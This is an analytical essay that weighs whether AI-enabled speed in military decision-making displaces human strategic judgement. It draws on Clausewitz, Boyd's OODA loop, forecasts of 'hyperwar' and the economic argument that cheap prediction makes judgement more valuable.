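# Does AI speed up military decisions enough to displace human strategic judgement?

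## The claim, and Clausewitz's account of war as the standard

In military decision-making, commanders and their staffs find out what is happening in a war, choose what to do and turn the choice into orders. Much of this is slow desk work. Analysts look through drone footage, officers compare conflicting reports, and planners draft alternative plans and calculate the fuel each would need. Armed forces now give parts of this work to machine learning, software that learns patterns from large sets of examples. It marks vehicles in images, merges readings from many sensors into one map, recommends targets and drafts plans. A program that gathers data and makes recommendations but leaves approval to a person is called a decision-support system.

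Advocates usually say that artificial intelligence (AI) saves time. Some people, hopefully or with alarm, extend this into a larger claim that AI shortens the interval between seeing something and acting on it, and that this moves strategy from people to software. Strategic judgement means deciding what a war is for, how much to sacrifice for it, which means are acceptable and when to stop. Software displaces that judgement if it in effect settles those questions, whether or not a human formally approves.

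AI could speed up military decisions without displacing human strategic judgement. A staff that used to need a day to pick out the enemy's ammunition depots might now need ten minutes, but ministers may still decide whether to strike depots across a neutral border and what they would accept in exchange for a ceasefire.

Human judgement can also be displaced without any increase in speed. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress in the Vietnam War by counting enemy dead, because captured ground meant little. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. The counts did not measure the Viet Cong's determination, and a later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought them an effective measure. The Pentagon had let a number replace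 part of its judgement of the war, at the pace of a monthly report. Evidence that an army has become faster therefore does not show, on its own, that people have stopped thinking about what the war is for.

### From a fighter pilot's loop to a slogan

Most of the language about speed in this debate comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 jets in Korea. He described air combat as a repeating loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what it is doing (turning to attack, say, or losing speed), chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so he has to look again. A pilot who completes this "OODA loop" faster than his opponent can act on current information while the opponent is still reacting to a situation that has changed.

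Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces how Boyd revised the early version of the loop between a 1976 paper and a last briefing in 1995, extending it to cover campaigns and strategy. Orientation became the central step. Boyd called it the "genetic code" of decision-making. Culture, training and experience determine what different people see in the same radar picture, and so shape all the other steps. On Raska's reading, Boyd thought that real advantage lay in disrupting the enemy's orientation until doubt turned into confusion and confusion into panic. Speed, surprise and deception all help to do this.

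The air war over Vietnam is a small example. American pilots had advanced missiles, but one of them, the AIM-7 Sparrow, succeeded less than 12 percent of the time, and radar coverage was patchy. In response, the US Navy opened the Top Gun school in 1969 to put pilots through realistic mock combat, and Raska reports a dramatic improvement. The school worked on how pilots understood a fight, without changing the radar.

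Boyd's ideas entered US Army doctrine in 1982 and a Marine Corps manual in 1989. From the mid-1990s they influenced "network-centric warfare", the effort to speed up decisions by linking sensors, headquarters and weapons, and in that context the loop came to mean cycle time. An article from JAPCC, a multinational centre that advises NATO on air power, objects to how people now use the loop to discuss AI. It argues that phrases such as "outpacing" the enemy's loop assume the enemy decides as we do, and that they neglect the quality and timing of decisions, since a fast decision can come at the wrong moment. It adds that a model of two pilots in similar aircraft may not scale to strategy, where many people work at different paces and depend on one another's results.

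White (2026), of the US Army War College, by contrast takes out-cycling the enemy to be Boyd's whole logic, which fits the early Boyd better than the late one. He argues that the loop is turning into a straight line he calls "predict-act", in which software forecasts the enemy's move and triggers a response with no decision in between. The disagreement about Boyd matters because current software helps most clearly with observing, and it is much less certain that it helps with orienting. Merging ten sensor feeds into one map shows a commander where the enemy's tanks are, but he still has to work out what they are doing there. Raska credits AI with helping on both steps, but warns that automating the loop may push orientation aside.

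### One bridge at three levels

The loop describes deciding in general. The kill chain covers only the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. Suppose a drone sees army trucks crossing a bridge twenty kilometres behind the front. Somebody has to confirm that the trucks are military, fix the position, choose a weapon, get permission, fire, and check whether the bridge is down. Suppose also that this took six hours last year and takes six minutes now.

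Soldiers sort the consequences by levels of war. At the tactical level, which covers single engagements, the trucks no longer get away. At the operational level, which covers campaigns, losing the bridge leaves the enemy's forces beyond the river short of shells, and a town may fall. At the strategic level, the government wants the enemy to give back a province, and losing the town could lead the enemy to negotiate or harden its resistance. The government may also want the bridge standing next month, for its own troops or for refugees. Six minutes makes an enormous difference at the tactical level and may make a considerable one at the operational level. Its strategic effect depends on matters outside the kill chain.

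### Friction, chance and the trained eye

Carl von Clausewitz was a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon and left a long, unfinished book, which his widow published in 1832. English readers long used J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, but Michael Howard and Peter Paret's version is now the standard. The book is a useful yardstick because it treats the confusion of real fighting and the political purpose of war together, and it contains an explicit argument about speed.

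In Book I, chapter 7, Clausewitz uses "friction" for everything that makes simple things difficult in war. He compares it to the experience of a traveller who expects two easy stages before nightfall, finds no fresh horses, then meets hills and bad roads in the dark, and is glad to reach a miserable inn. Fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Danger and exhaustion add to the difficulty, because an army consists of individuals and the least important of them can hold up the rest. Software does not tire, so a program that searches images all night removes some of this friction. But Clausewitz adds that friction in war is everywhere, not confined to a few points as in mechanics. An army that speeds up one step will soon meet resistance at the next: the analyst who must check the target, the gun without shells, the radio link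 that the enemy has jammed. New tools also cause new problems, such as bad data.

Clausewitz's account of war also includes chance and an opponent who reacts. He opens Book I, chapter 1 of *On War* with the image of two wrestlers, and says that no other human activity is so like a gambling game. He also calls war a calculation of probabilities, which computers can help with up to a point. Gallitelli, an Italian army major who distrusts formulas for victory, grants that force ratios and casualty estimates are useful, and cites the analyst Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991.

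Calculation is difficult in war because the enemy reacts. Clausewitz wrote that war is "not the action of a living power upon an inanimate mass". A forecast does not change the weather, but an enemy who learns what the software looks for will hide it or fake it. Gallitelli argues that predictions based on past campaigns cannot show when an adversary will do something unlike them, and cites Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022. Human experts also failed to foresee these, so the limit applies to military staffs as much as to machines. They might differ in how quickly they detect that the old pattern no longer holds.

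In Book I, chapter 3, Clausewitz writes that three-quarters of what a commander must reckon with lies in uncertainty, and that he needs two qualities to get through it. *Coup d'oeil*, French for a glance, is the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind misses, or finds only after long reflection. Resolution is the courage to act on that truth and bear the responsibility. This is already a theory of fast decision, in which the speed comes from a trained person. Clausewitz thought *coup d'oeil* mattered more in tactics, though strategy needs it too. He also noticed that more information can leave a commander less certain, because it arrives piece by piece and each piece challenges a decision he has already made. By that account, a faster feed of information might make a commander hesitate more, or tempt him, when tired, to let the machine decide.

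*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) raises a longer-term concern. Officers acquire this eye by practice, so an officer who habitually accepts a program's recommendation may never acquire it. The argument is plausible, but a single campaign can hardly test it because it concerns how a generation of commanders learns.

### Why wars pause

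The passages of *On War* that bear most directly on speed are about inactivity. In Book I, chapter 1, Clausewitz asks why armies have spent most of their wars standing still. He finds this puzzling because, if waiting helps one side, it must hurt the other, which ought to attack now. One side should therefore always have a reason to fight, and a war should continue without a break once it has begun.

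In Book III, chapter 16, Clausewitz gives three causes of inaction in war. The first is that people dread danger and responsibility, so they put things off. The second is that they see badly, especially the enemy's situation, and both sides may believe at once that waiting favours them. (In an earlier chapter he says that commanders overrate the enemy more often than they underrate him, which adds to the delay.) The third is that defence is stronger than attack, which he illustrates with figurative arithmetic. Let *a* be an army's strength and *b* the extra strength that defending confers. An army that leaves its position to attack loses *b*, and the opponent, now the defender, gains it. The difference between *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* is 2*b*, so two armies facing each other can both be too weak to attack.

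Clausewitz calls these causes counterweights that keep the clockwork from running too fast. He argues that the slower a war goes, the more easily a general can repair an error. Unbroken action would inflame passions and tie each act more closely to the next, making every act more dangerous. He concludes that a real war lasts long enough for a "guiding intelligence" to steer it. If war were a single discharge, like a mine going off, it would displace the policy that had started it and follow only its own laws.

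Clausewitz's account already includes the idea of displacement and states the condition for it. If AI really compressed war into something like a single discharge, then by his own reasoning policy would no longer direct it. This partly answers the obvious objection that anyone who judges war by a book from 1832 will find human judgement in charge every time.

AI plainly weakens two of the three counterweights, because software has no dread of responsibility and better sensors reduce ignorance of the enemy. It is far less obvious that AI weakens defence, which it might instead strengthen. Clausewitz also says that the very long pauses in older wars had a political cause. Governments with little at stake did not want to risk much, and better sensors do not remove that reluctance.

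Clausewitz still opposed delay. In Book VIII, on war plans, he calls every unnecessary expenditure of time a waste of power, and he scorns cabinets that drift along by routine until an energetic enemy arrives. He wanted armies to carry out a plan fast, which leaves open the question of where the plan comes from.

### Policy as the governing logic

Clausewitz argues that war takes its logic from politics. War continues the dealings between states, with other means added (Book I, chapter 1, and Book VIII, chapter 6B). He writes that it has its own grammar but not its own logic. Grammar covers matters such as how far a column can march in a day, while logic concerns why it marches. The Strategy Bridge's *Logic and Grammar* (2020) concludes that nobody can separate a war from the policy that triggers it, runs through it and continues after the fighting ends.

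In chapter 6B, Clausewitz says that political considerations do not determine where sentries are posted, but that they do shape the plan for a war or a campaign, "and often even for a battle". This makes it hard to divide decisions neatly, with machines taking the tactical ones and people keeping the strategic ones. Whether to strike a bridge, for example, may be a tactical decision, but it becomes a political one too if refugees are crossing.

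Clausewitz also ridicules the demand that a government list the available means for a general and have him draw up a purely military plan. A planning program is in the same position as that general when it receives a list of forces and returns courses of action (options that state which forces do what, where and when). Those options will reflect the political purpose only if somebody has included it in the program or its inputs.

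The same chapter also supports the opposite view. Clausewitz wanted the commander-in-chief in the cabinet, and observed that this works only when the government is near enough to the fighting to make decisions without serious loss of time. Slow messages weakened political control in his day. A government that learns of events sooner can direct its war more closely, so faster information may strengthen the judgement it is said to displace.

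The French Revolutionary Wars offer a loose precedent. In the 1790s French armies fought with an energy that made older methods useless, and many observers looked for the explanation in the art of war. Clausewitz found it in politics, arguing that the Revolution had changed the state and the condition of its people, and that the new warfare followed from this. The dispute over AI is whether a change that begins in software also depends on politics.

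Not everyone fully accepts Clausewitz's view. An article in Military Strategy Magazine leaves open the possibility that war has a logic of its own, and describes policy as sovereign but not absolute. Governments can change a war's aims and the level of effort, and can judge when the costs exceed the benefits, but once they choose to fight they accept the rules of fighting. Clausewitz concedes nearly as much when he says that the political aim is no "despotic lawgiver" and has to fit the means. A government that raises or lowers its aims because its weapons have improved has therefore not yet lost control, and would do so only if it stopped reconsidering those aims.

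### Three questions to put to every case

Clausewitz's account yields three questions for any war, exercise or warning system in which AI has made something faster.

1. Does speed remove friction, or move it elsewhere? The time saved at one step counts only beside the delays, shortages and errors at the others.
2. Does the system cope with chance and with an opponent who adapts? Results from the first days say little, because the enemy has not yet answered.
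3. Who sets the aim, the limits and the end? The evidence lies in who chose the objectives, who put some targets out of bounds, who called a halt, and whether these people changed their minds while the fighting went on.

How well software handles friction and adaptation does not show whether it displaces human judgement about aims. A government that knows what it wants can use excellent software and still set its own aims, while even software that works badly can displace that judgement, much as the body count did in Vietnam.

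### Three degrees of machine influence

"AI made the decision" can describe very different situations, and the bridge helps to keep them apart.

Software may act within limits that people have set in advance, an arrangement called pre-delegation. For example, an officer authorises strikes on military columns crossing the bridge at night but forbids them when civilian vehicles are present, and the system decides when to strike within those limits. White's "predict-act" is also pre-delegation, at least by design, because the machine fires once its confidence passes a threshold chosen by the commander. White would set that threshold close to certainty in an ambiguous crisis and lower in a fast defensive fight. Some air-defence systems already work this way.

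Software may instead shape the options people choose from. For example, a program that ranks targets by counting trucks per hour might put a bridge above a rail yard and a fuel depot. The officer can choose freely among the three, but he is never shown the option of leaving the bridge intact for next month's advance.

Software may instead end up setting the aims. Headquarters works down the list and reports the number of crossings destroyed, but nobody in authority asks whether this is bringing the province any nearer, or somebody asks too late to matter. Human strategic judgement is then displaced because people have let the list stand in for the purpose, which can happen even if the machine has no ambitions of its own.

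In all of these situations, an officer may press the same button and the log will record the same name and time, so formal approval cannot show how deep the machine's influence goes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe political choices that designers build into a system where commanders cannot see them. One such choice could be how much risk to civilians is acceptable in order to destroy a truck. An officer who approves the system's output also approves that choice, without knowing that anyone made it. Conversely, a gun that fires without approval may stay entirely within limits that a cabinet debated for weeks.

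Approval rates do not help much either. Officers may accept 95% of a system's recommendations because the recommendations are excellent or because they have stopped checking them. It is more informative to ask whether officers could see what the software had left out, had the time and authority to refuse, and ever turned down an accurate target because hitting it would not serve the war's purpose. Someone above them must also have been able to change the aim or stop the war while the system was still producing targets.

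## The forecast of machine-speed war and the arguments against it

For about a decade, some soldiers and technologists have predicted wars that will leave people too little time to check what software has left out, reject one of its targets or change the war's aim.

### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, gave the prediction its best-known name in their 2017 article "On Hyperwar". In a passage that the American Security Project quotes, they defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. According to an extract from a book they wrote, people would give broad instructions, and machines would plan the mission, carry it out and adapt it, making thousands of decisions without further human input.

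Husain was more careful when a journalist questioned him. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he said that AI would shrink the loop "to nothingness" and make it almost impossible to keep humans in it in most places, but that commanders could still supply intent and people would still choose whether to start a war. He did not think hyperwar would make Clausewitz's view of chance obsolete, and he warned against both giving up human control too soon and keeping too much of it. His caution is somewhat surprising because his company sold AI products.

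Taken at his word, Husain was forecasting pre-delegation on an enormous scale. But the "intent" that humans supply may amount to very little. If a general supplies two sentences and a machine draws up the campaign, the plan will contain many choices about cost, acceptable means and when to stop that the general may never look for. However, the forecast is less sweeping than it sounds. *AI Will Change War* (2021), a summary of a later talk by the two men, predicts that hyperwar will eventually minimise human control over "most decisions". Since a war may involve a million decisions about where to point a sensor and a dozen about what the war is for, machines could make nearly all of them without making any strategic ones.

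The Chinese counterpart of hyperwar is the "battlefield singularity", the point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. English readers know the idea mainly from *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language sources on the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Kania attributes it to "certain PLA thinkers", but her notes for the passage cite a single article, published by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College in March 2016, the month Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Kania describes high-level PLA seminars about the match and one Chinese commentary that likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Even in the future Chen described, humans would stay "on the loop", keeping final authority without taking part in each decision.

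One article by a staff-college author is weak evidence of what the PLA intends, and Kania notes that the PLA had no formal AI strategy at the time. She also gives reasons why it might refuse to hand decisions over to AI. Its commanders centralise authority and distrust subordinates, sometimes bypassing several ranks to direct individual units. That distrust could extend to AI, but it could equally lead commanders to prefer AI because it lets them rely less on subordinates. The PLA also belongs to the Communist Party, which has had trouble with software whose output it can't fully control. In 2017, Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party.

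Newer versions of the forecast, such as White's "predict-act" (2026), deal with headquarters as much as weapons. A recent article in Military Strategy Magazine imagines an exhausted officer, Rostova, whose screen reports a hostile drone swarm in NATO airspace over the Baltics. The system's confidence is 98.7 percent, and it recommends lethal fire. She fears starting a wider war and asks for someone on the ground to look first.

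Some researchers do not think speed is the main change. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines, whereas older accounts described them as only speeding up what staffs already did. The foreword, which carries a note that AI helped to write it, warns against expecting an advantage from "replacing military judgment with faster computation".

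The forecasts mix together three arguments, about competition, opacity and filtering. Each of them could be right while the other two are wrong.

### Competition

Husain put the competition argument in one phrase when he warned of "tight enemy OODA loops". Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. When similar forces fight, the one that completes its decision loop sooner gains an advantage that the other cannot make up elsewhere.
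2. A person at "decide" makes the loop far slower than software alone would.
3. Armies that keep the person there will therefore lose, or will foresee this and remove him.
4. Removing people from "decide" removes them from strategy.

The argument is powerful because it does not depend on any government wanting machine-speed war. A government that dislikes autonomous weapons may still adopt them because it expects its rival to do so.

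Even if the premises about speed hold, at least for a duel between missiles and interceptors, the conclusion about strategy does not follow, because people can delegate decisions in advance. A general who writes the rules before an engagement has still decided something about it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, note that one human judgement can then govern many cases, and they expect this to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation. Strategic decisions, such as whether a cabinet should agree to a ceasefire, also don't have to be made at the speed of a missile engagement. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, quotes Boyd's own view that the cycle lengthens with each level of organisation, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm of those above.

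The premise that faster decisions bring an advantage is also weaker outside direct combat, because a slower enemy can avoid competing on speed. It can disperse, hide, wait, or put political pressure on the other side's allies and voters.

This reply is limited because Monday's rules do not cover what nobody foresaw on Monday. And if machines on both sides could fight a war to its end before the two governments had met, slower strategic decisions would have nothing left to control. This is the case Clausewitz described as a single discharge. The competition argument therefore succeeds as an argument about strategy only if wars lose their pauses, which its advocates have so far mostly asserted.

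### Opacity

The opacity argument concerns the quality of machine advice more than its speed.

1. AI systems will come to devise better strategies than human commanders can.
2. The more original a strategy is, the harder it is for a person to see why it should work.
3. In battle nobody has time for a full explanation, and a simplified one may omit the real grounds.
4. A commander who rejects advice because he cannot follow it will do worse than one who accepts it.
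5. Commanders will therefore carry out strategies that they cannot assess.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that as AI becomes more inventive, it becomes harder to understand why a decision is best, until the reasons exceed what people can grasp intuitively. The article concludes that there are practical limits to demanding fully comprehensible explanations.

It is hard to establish that a machine is a better strategist than a human commander. AlphaGo's odd moves convinced people because Go has a score and a program can play it millions of times. Nobody has such a record for strategies in war. Each war happens once, against a new enemy, and the participants may still be arguing decades later about who won. US Army War College Press' *From Reliability to Fit* similarly argues that testing for reliability works reasonably well for AI systems that classify objects or summarise reports,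 but less well for systems that generate plans or predict what an enemy will do. A machine might well be the better strategist without anyone being able to know it, in which case the commander would have no good reason to defer to it.

People can also use advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. When Eisenhower launched the Normandy landings in June 1944, he relied on a weather forecast that he could not have produced or checked. He could still weigh the consequences of a wrong forecast against those of a delay, because the forecast did not include a judgement about what the invasion was worth. A recommendation to give up a port and hold a ridge includes such a judgement, because somebody or something has already compared the value of the two. A commander can ask for the forecast and the valuation separately, and opacity threatens his judgement mainly when he receives them combined.

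One part of the argument holds even if the machines are mediocre. Generals who lose after overriding the software will face an inquiry, but they can blame the software if they lose after following it. Officers might therefore defer to a system with a good reputation long before it deserved one.

### Filtering

The filtering argument assumes the least about future technology.

1. Sensors collect far more than anyone can look at, so software selects what people see.
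2. People usually cannot see what the software rejected.
3. Nobody can choose an option that he does not know he has.
4. The selection therefore settles part of the choice before anyone makes it.

Johnson draws this point from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that software gains power over people's "cognitive intake" when it selects which data to present and how, without showing what it left out. Johnson then asks, without answering, whether a human decision to use force, based on data that algorithms have mined, combined and interpreted, contains any more human agency than an autonomous machine's decision. One answer is that it contains little more unless the person can get at the data the software left out.

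These problems do not depend on speed, but speed makes them worse. An officer who can check the raw images behind four recommendations a day cannot do so for forty an hour. Johnson also cites research in which people deferred to machines more readily as the work became more demanding, hurried and stressful.

The best answer is that staffs have always filtered what commanders see. A colonel who reads two hundred reports and gives the general six has also settled part of the general's choice, and he keeps no list of the reports he left out. Software can keep that list, and an inspector can rerun the software with different settings to see what changes, which he can't do with a colonel. Governments also have other sources, such as ambassadors, allies and newspapers, so an option missing from a target list may still reach the cabinet. Filtering displaces strategic judgement only when it hides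 a strategically important option that no other source supplies.

That answer is good, but it assumes that the filters differ, as they do when twenty colonels each overlook different things. If twenty headquarters use the same program, they all miss the same thing, and no dissenting report reveals the omission. This is the hardest of the three arguments to dismiss, even though it has the least to do with machine-speed war.

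### Cheap prediction and expensive judgement

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist, expect AI to make people more important in war. They made this argument in a 2020 essay and again in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as labelling a blurred shape as a truck or estimating where the truck will be in an hour. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They describe recent machine learning as a technology for prediction, which can optimise for values that somebody has given it but does not understand why the result matters.

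Rostova's drone swarm shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that the swarm is real and hostile, *V* the good done by shooting down a real one, and *C* the harm done by firing at something else. If she compares firing with holding fire, firing is the better choice on average when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *C*/*V* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.987, the right-hand side of the second inequality is about 76. She should fire if a mistaken shot would do less than 76 times as much harm as a correct shot does good, and otherwise hold. This assumes the machine's 98.7 percent is accurate, which is generous, since in a real crisis nobody would have had many such swarms to check it against. Better sensors can improve *p* but can't determine *C*/*V*, which depends on how much her government minds the risk of a wider war. White's threshold for automatic fire is a ratio of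 this kind that somebody wrote down in advance.

The next step in the argument is the economic principle that when a good becomes cheaper, people want more of its complements, the goods they use with it. If bread becomes cheaper, for example, people buy more butter. Machine learning makes prediction much easier, so armies will make many more predictions. Each one requires data and a judgement about what to do with the result, so these complements become more valuable.

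War is short of both. Its data are sparse, because wars are rare, and often false, because the enemy is lying. Its judgements are difficult, because allies, ministers and generals disagree about what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
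| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They also note that industrial machinery took over much of "act" and digital networks took over much of "observe". Each time, the strain moved to another part of the loop and often created more human work there, which is one reason headquarters grew. They expect AI to have the same effect, with junior soldiers needing to understand the politics around them well enough to guide the software, and the technology well enough to repair it.

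If AI becomes good at solving a military problem, a clever opponent changes the problem. The opponent feeds the AI false data, places forces where any attack will cause a scandal, or tries to weaken the public's belief that the war is legitimate. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think that AI-enabled wars may be long, confused and indecisive, which is close to the opposite of hyperwar.

This is the most careful argument against the forecast, and it explains well why a faster army might need more staff officers. But armies won't necessarily use more judgement because it has become more valuable. An army that makes ten thousand predictions a day and has time to think about fifty of them may let a default setting decide the rest, as McNamara's Pentagon did with the body count. Goldfarb and Lindsay show that neglecting judgement would be harmful, but armies have made harmful choices before and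 could neglect it anyway.

Some matters of judgement may also become matters of prediction. A program given everything a defence minister ever wrote could try to predict what she would want, treating her judgement as one more unknown to estimate. That might be adequate for routine cases, but it is least reliable when the minister has not yet made up her mind, as is usual in a crisis.

Finally, the two men equate prediction with Boyd's "orient". Johnson uses the word in the broader sense Boyd gave it in his later work. If that sense is the right one, software covers less of the loop than their economic account implies.

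This kind of argument can become impossible to test, because a believer could classify each success of military AI as a task with clear aims and each failure as a task that needed judgement. To prevent this, somebody has to place each task in the table before seeing the result. The theory would then be weakened if armies repeatedly did well with software that ran operations with poor data and disputed aims while people's role in them shrank. It would also be weakened if headquarters that adopted AI cut the staff and time they spend on weighing aims and fought no worse, or if opponents tried to change the problem and the software adapted.

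Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a precedent. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically, and its planners justified the automation by the speed required. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised on its computing. He argued that the programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. He wrote that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls, but a war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

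If Parnas was right, the shortage of time that made automation attractive also ruled out the people needed to make it work. He was judging the methods of his day, which required programmers to write out their assumptions in detail. A learning system can pick up patterns that nobody has spelled out, but it still needs examples, and an enemy can keep a new weapon out of them. Lindsay also jokes that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be. AI has advanced a lot since he wrote that, so Parnas's argument is the better one to rely on.

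### Can a machine guess what the enemy is up to?

Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further than the economic argument in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They argue that machine learning is the wrong kind of reasoning for tactical as well as strategic command, and that more data or computing power will not help.

To make their case, they distinguish three forms of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If the enemy repairs only bridges he means to cross, and he is repairing this one, then he means to cross it. Induction generalises from examples. An attack followed thirty of the last forty bridge repairs, so an attack is likely now. Abduction starts from a puzzling fact and looks for an explanation. The enemy is repairing this bridge in daylight with no troops nearby, and the explanation that fits best is that he wants to be seen repairing it.

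CIA's *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025) describes abduction as the kind of inference that intelligence officers use most. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues 'Abductive' Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) gives the example of an analyst who works back from unusual troop movements, detected by satellite, to the most likely intention behind them. Intelligence agencies were already looking for software that could do this, but few such tools existed.

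Hunter and Bowen argue that machine learning cannot command because command requires abduction, machine learning performs induction, and neither can stand in for the other. This argument fitted the systems that most armies had in 2023. A program trained to recognise tanks in photographs cannot work out why the tanks are there. AI victories in contests with fixed rules do not refute the argument either. Hunter and Bowen mention AlphaDogfight, the simulated air combat in which an AI beat an F-16 pilot in 2020, and note Goldfarb and Lindsay's observation that a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted to complicated ones. They also cite a human player's victory over a Go program in 2023, seven years after Lee Sedol's defeat.

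Systems that reason in language are a harder case. A large language model told about the daylight repair and the missing troops will readily suggest a deception, along with several other explanations. The argument depends on what the system can do, so it isn't enough to object that the model learned to do this by predicting words, which is induction on a vast scale. People also learn from experience what is plausible, and if "induction" covers everything a learner gets from examples, it covers a good deal of human abduction too.

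Most military deception is old. Soldiers have faked camps and leaked false plans for centuries, and the model can draw on a large literature about such ruses. A defender could reply that the model only recombines ruses it has read about, while a commander must sometimes think of something new. But new moves are rare, and human staffs miss them too.

Hunter and Bowen restrict their claim to "narrow" AI and write that "general" AI exists only in science fiction. That distinction seemed safer in 2023 than it does now, when a single model can translate, write software and draft military plans. They also describe undecidability, the mathematical result that no general procedure can answer certain questions, as the biggest hurdle for AI in command. They cite a proof that no procedure can always work out who will win a game of *Magic: The Gathering*. But the same limit applies to human players,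 who still sometimes win, and a general only needs a better plan than the enemy's, not a complete solution.

The claim that machine learning cannot in principle do what command requires no longer looks sound for language models, but a weaker claim still holds. It is easy to produce five explanations but difficult to choose the right one when an enemy has worked hard to make the wrong one attractive, and nobody has shown that language models do this dependably. Good results in examinations and planning exercises would not settle the question, because examiners do not usually try to deceive candidates. A proper test would give language models and experienced officers intelligence files from real deceptions that the models could not have read about. It would record whether each group produced the correct explanation, how high they ranked it, and how soon they dropped the false one as more reports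 came in.

Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, reaches a similar conclusion. He expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts, but not to eliminate surprise or to be dependable for judgement. His argument is safer because much of it rests on information problems that would remain even if AI reasoned perfectly: agencies can't collect everything, adversaries corrupt what agencies do collect, and classification rules prevent agencies from combining it.

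### Effects that climb, and minds unlike ours

Everyone in this debate accepts some automation of tactics. Johnson, like Clausewitz, doubts that tactics can be separated from strategy, and he concludes that keeping AI at the tactical level does little to contain its influence. He also thinks the boundary between machine prediction and human judgement weakens because tired people defer to machines, bureaucracies bend intelligence to suit policy, and rival states fear being second.

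He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated technology. Perrow worried most about systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody predicted, and tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Two networks of fast weapons facing each other across a border would be a fair example.

One of Johnson's cases is medical triage. NATO's transformation command has been working with Johns Hopkins University on a digital assistant that would help decide which casualties to treat first. When a bomb injures soldiers and civilians together, as at Kabul airport in 2021, whether to treat an allied soldier before a badly hurt local child is a moral question as well as a technical one, and it quickly becomes political.

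Johnson is right that the effects of tactical AI can't be confined to tactics, but this doesn't mean that tactical software takes over strategy. The US Marine general Charles Krulak coined the phrase "strategic corporal" in the 1990s for the junior soldier whose mistake can damage a whole campaign. The corporal affects strategy but doesn't decide it, because his government can still apologise, change the rules or withdraw. The same is true of software that fires on the wrong convoy, as long as the government has the time and the will to respond. AI would begin to displace human strategic judgement if such events came so quickly, or in such numbers, that ministers did nothing but react to them.

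In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, treats strategy as a product of human psychology, which evolved in small groups that had to judge friends and enemies. AI does not share that biology and would reach decisions, including decisions to attack or escalate, by very different processes. Payne thinks this would alter strategy more deeply than new weapons have. His argument would apply even if the machines were accurate and ministers had plenty of time.

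The practical worry is about deterrence. To threaten an opponent successfully, a government has to guess what he fears and how he will interpret the threat. People do this badly, but they have the same kind of mind as their opponent. A machine has no fear of death and no career to protect. It would also lack the dread of responsibility that Clausewitz described, so relying on its advice could remove a restraint that nobody had recognised as useful. A president who used a machine to interpret the enemy might adopt some of its outlook, even while making every decision himself.

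Hunter and Bowen argue that Payne is inconsistent about whether war has boundaries that a machine could work within. A newer difficulty is that Payne formed the theory before large language models, which learn from human writing, became common. These models may reproduce human fear and pride, at least in what they write, or they may imitate the vocabulary but behave quite differently. Payne has since tested such models in simulated nuclear crises, which is a better way to find out than arguing about their nature.

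### What would tell the positions apart

Nearly all these writers expect software to find and strike targets faster, so more evidence of a faster kill chain would not favour any of them over the others. Evidence on questions where their predictions differ would be more useful.

The most telling evidence for the competition argument would be an army that lost because its people took too long to approve actions, not because it lacked shells or had misread the enemy. Showing this would require timings for each step of the loop. If approval took two minutes and the ammunition took two days, removing the officer would have saved very little time. The argument would also be stronger if both sides in a long war steadily gave up human approval and the pauses for political decisions disappeared along with it.

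To show that opacity displaces human judgement, researchers would need a case in which a commander disagreed with a machine's strategy, could not follow its reasoning and carried out the strategy anyway. Few archives contain such a case, and officers who accept good target lists are not examples of it. Filtering is easier to study, at least in principle. An experimenter could give two staffs the same raw material, have the software hide one important option from one of them, and see whether that staff finds it anyway. In a real war, investigators would need the list of what the system rejected, and armies rarely publish such lists.

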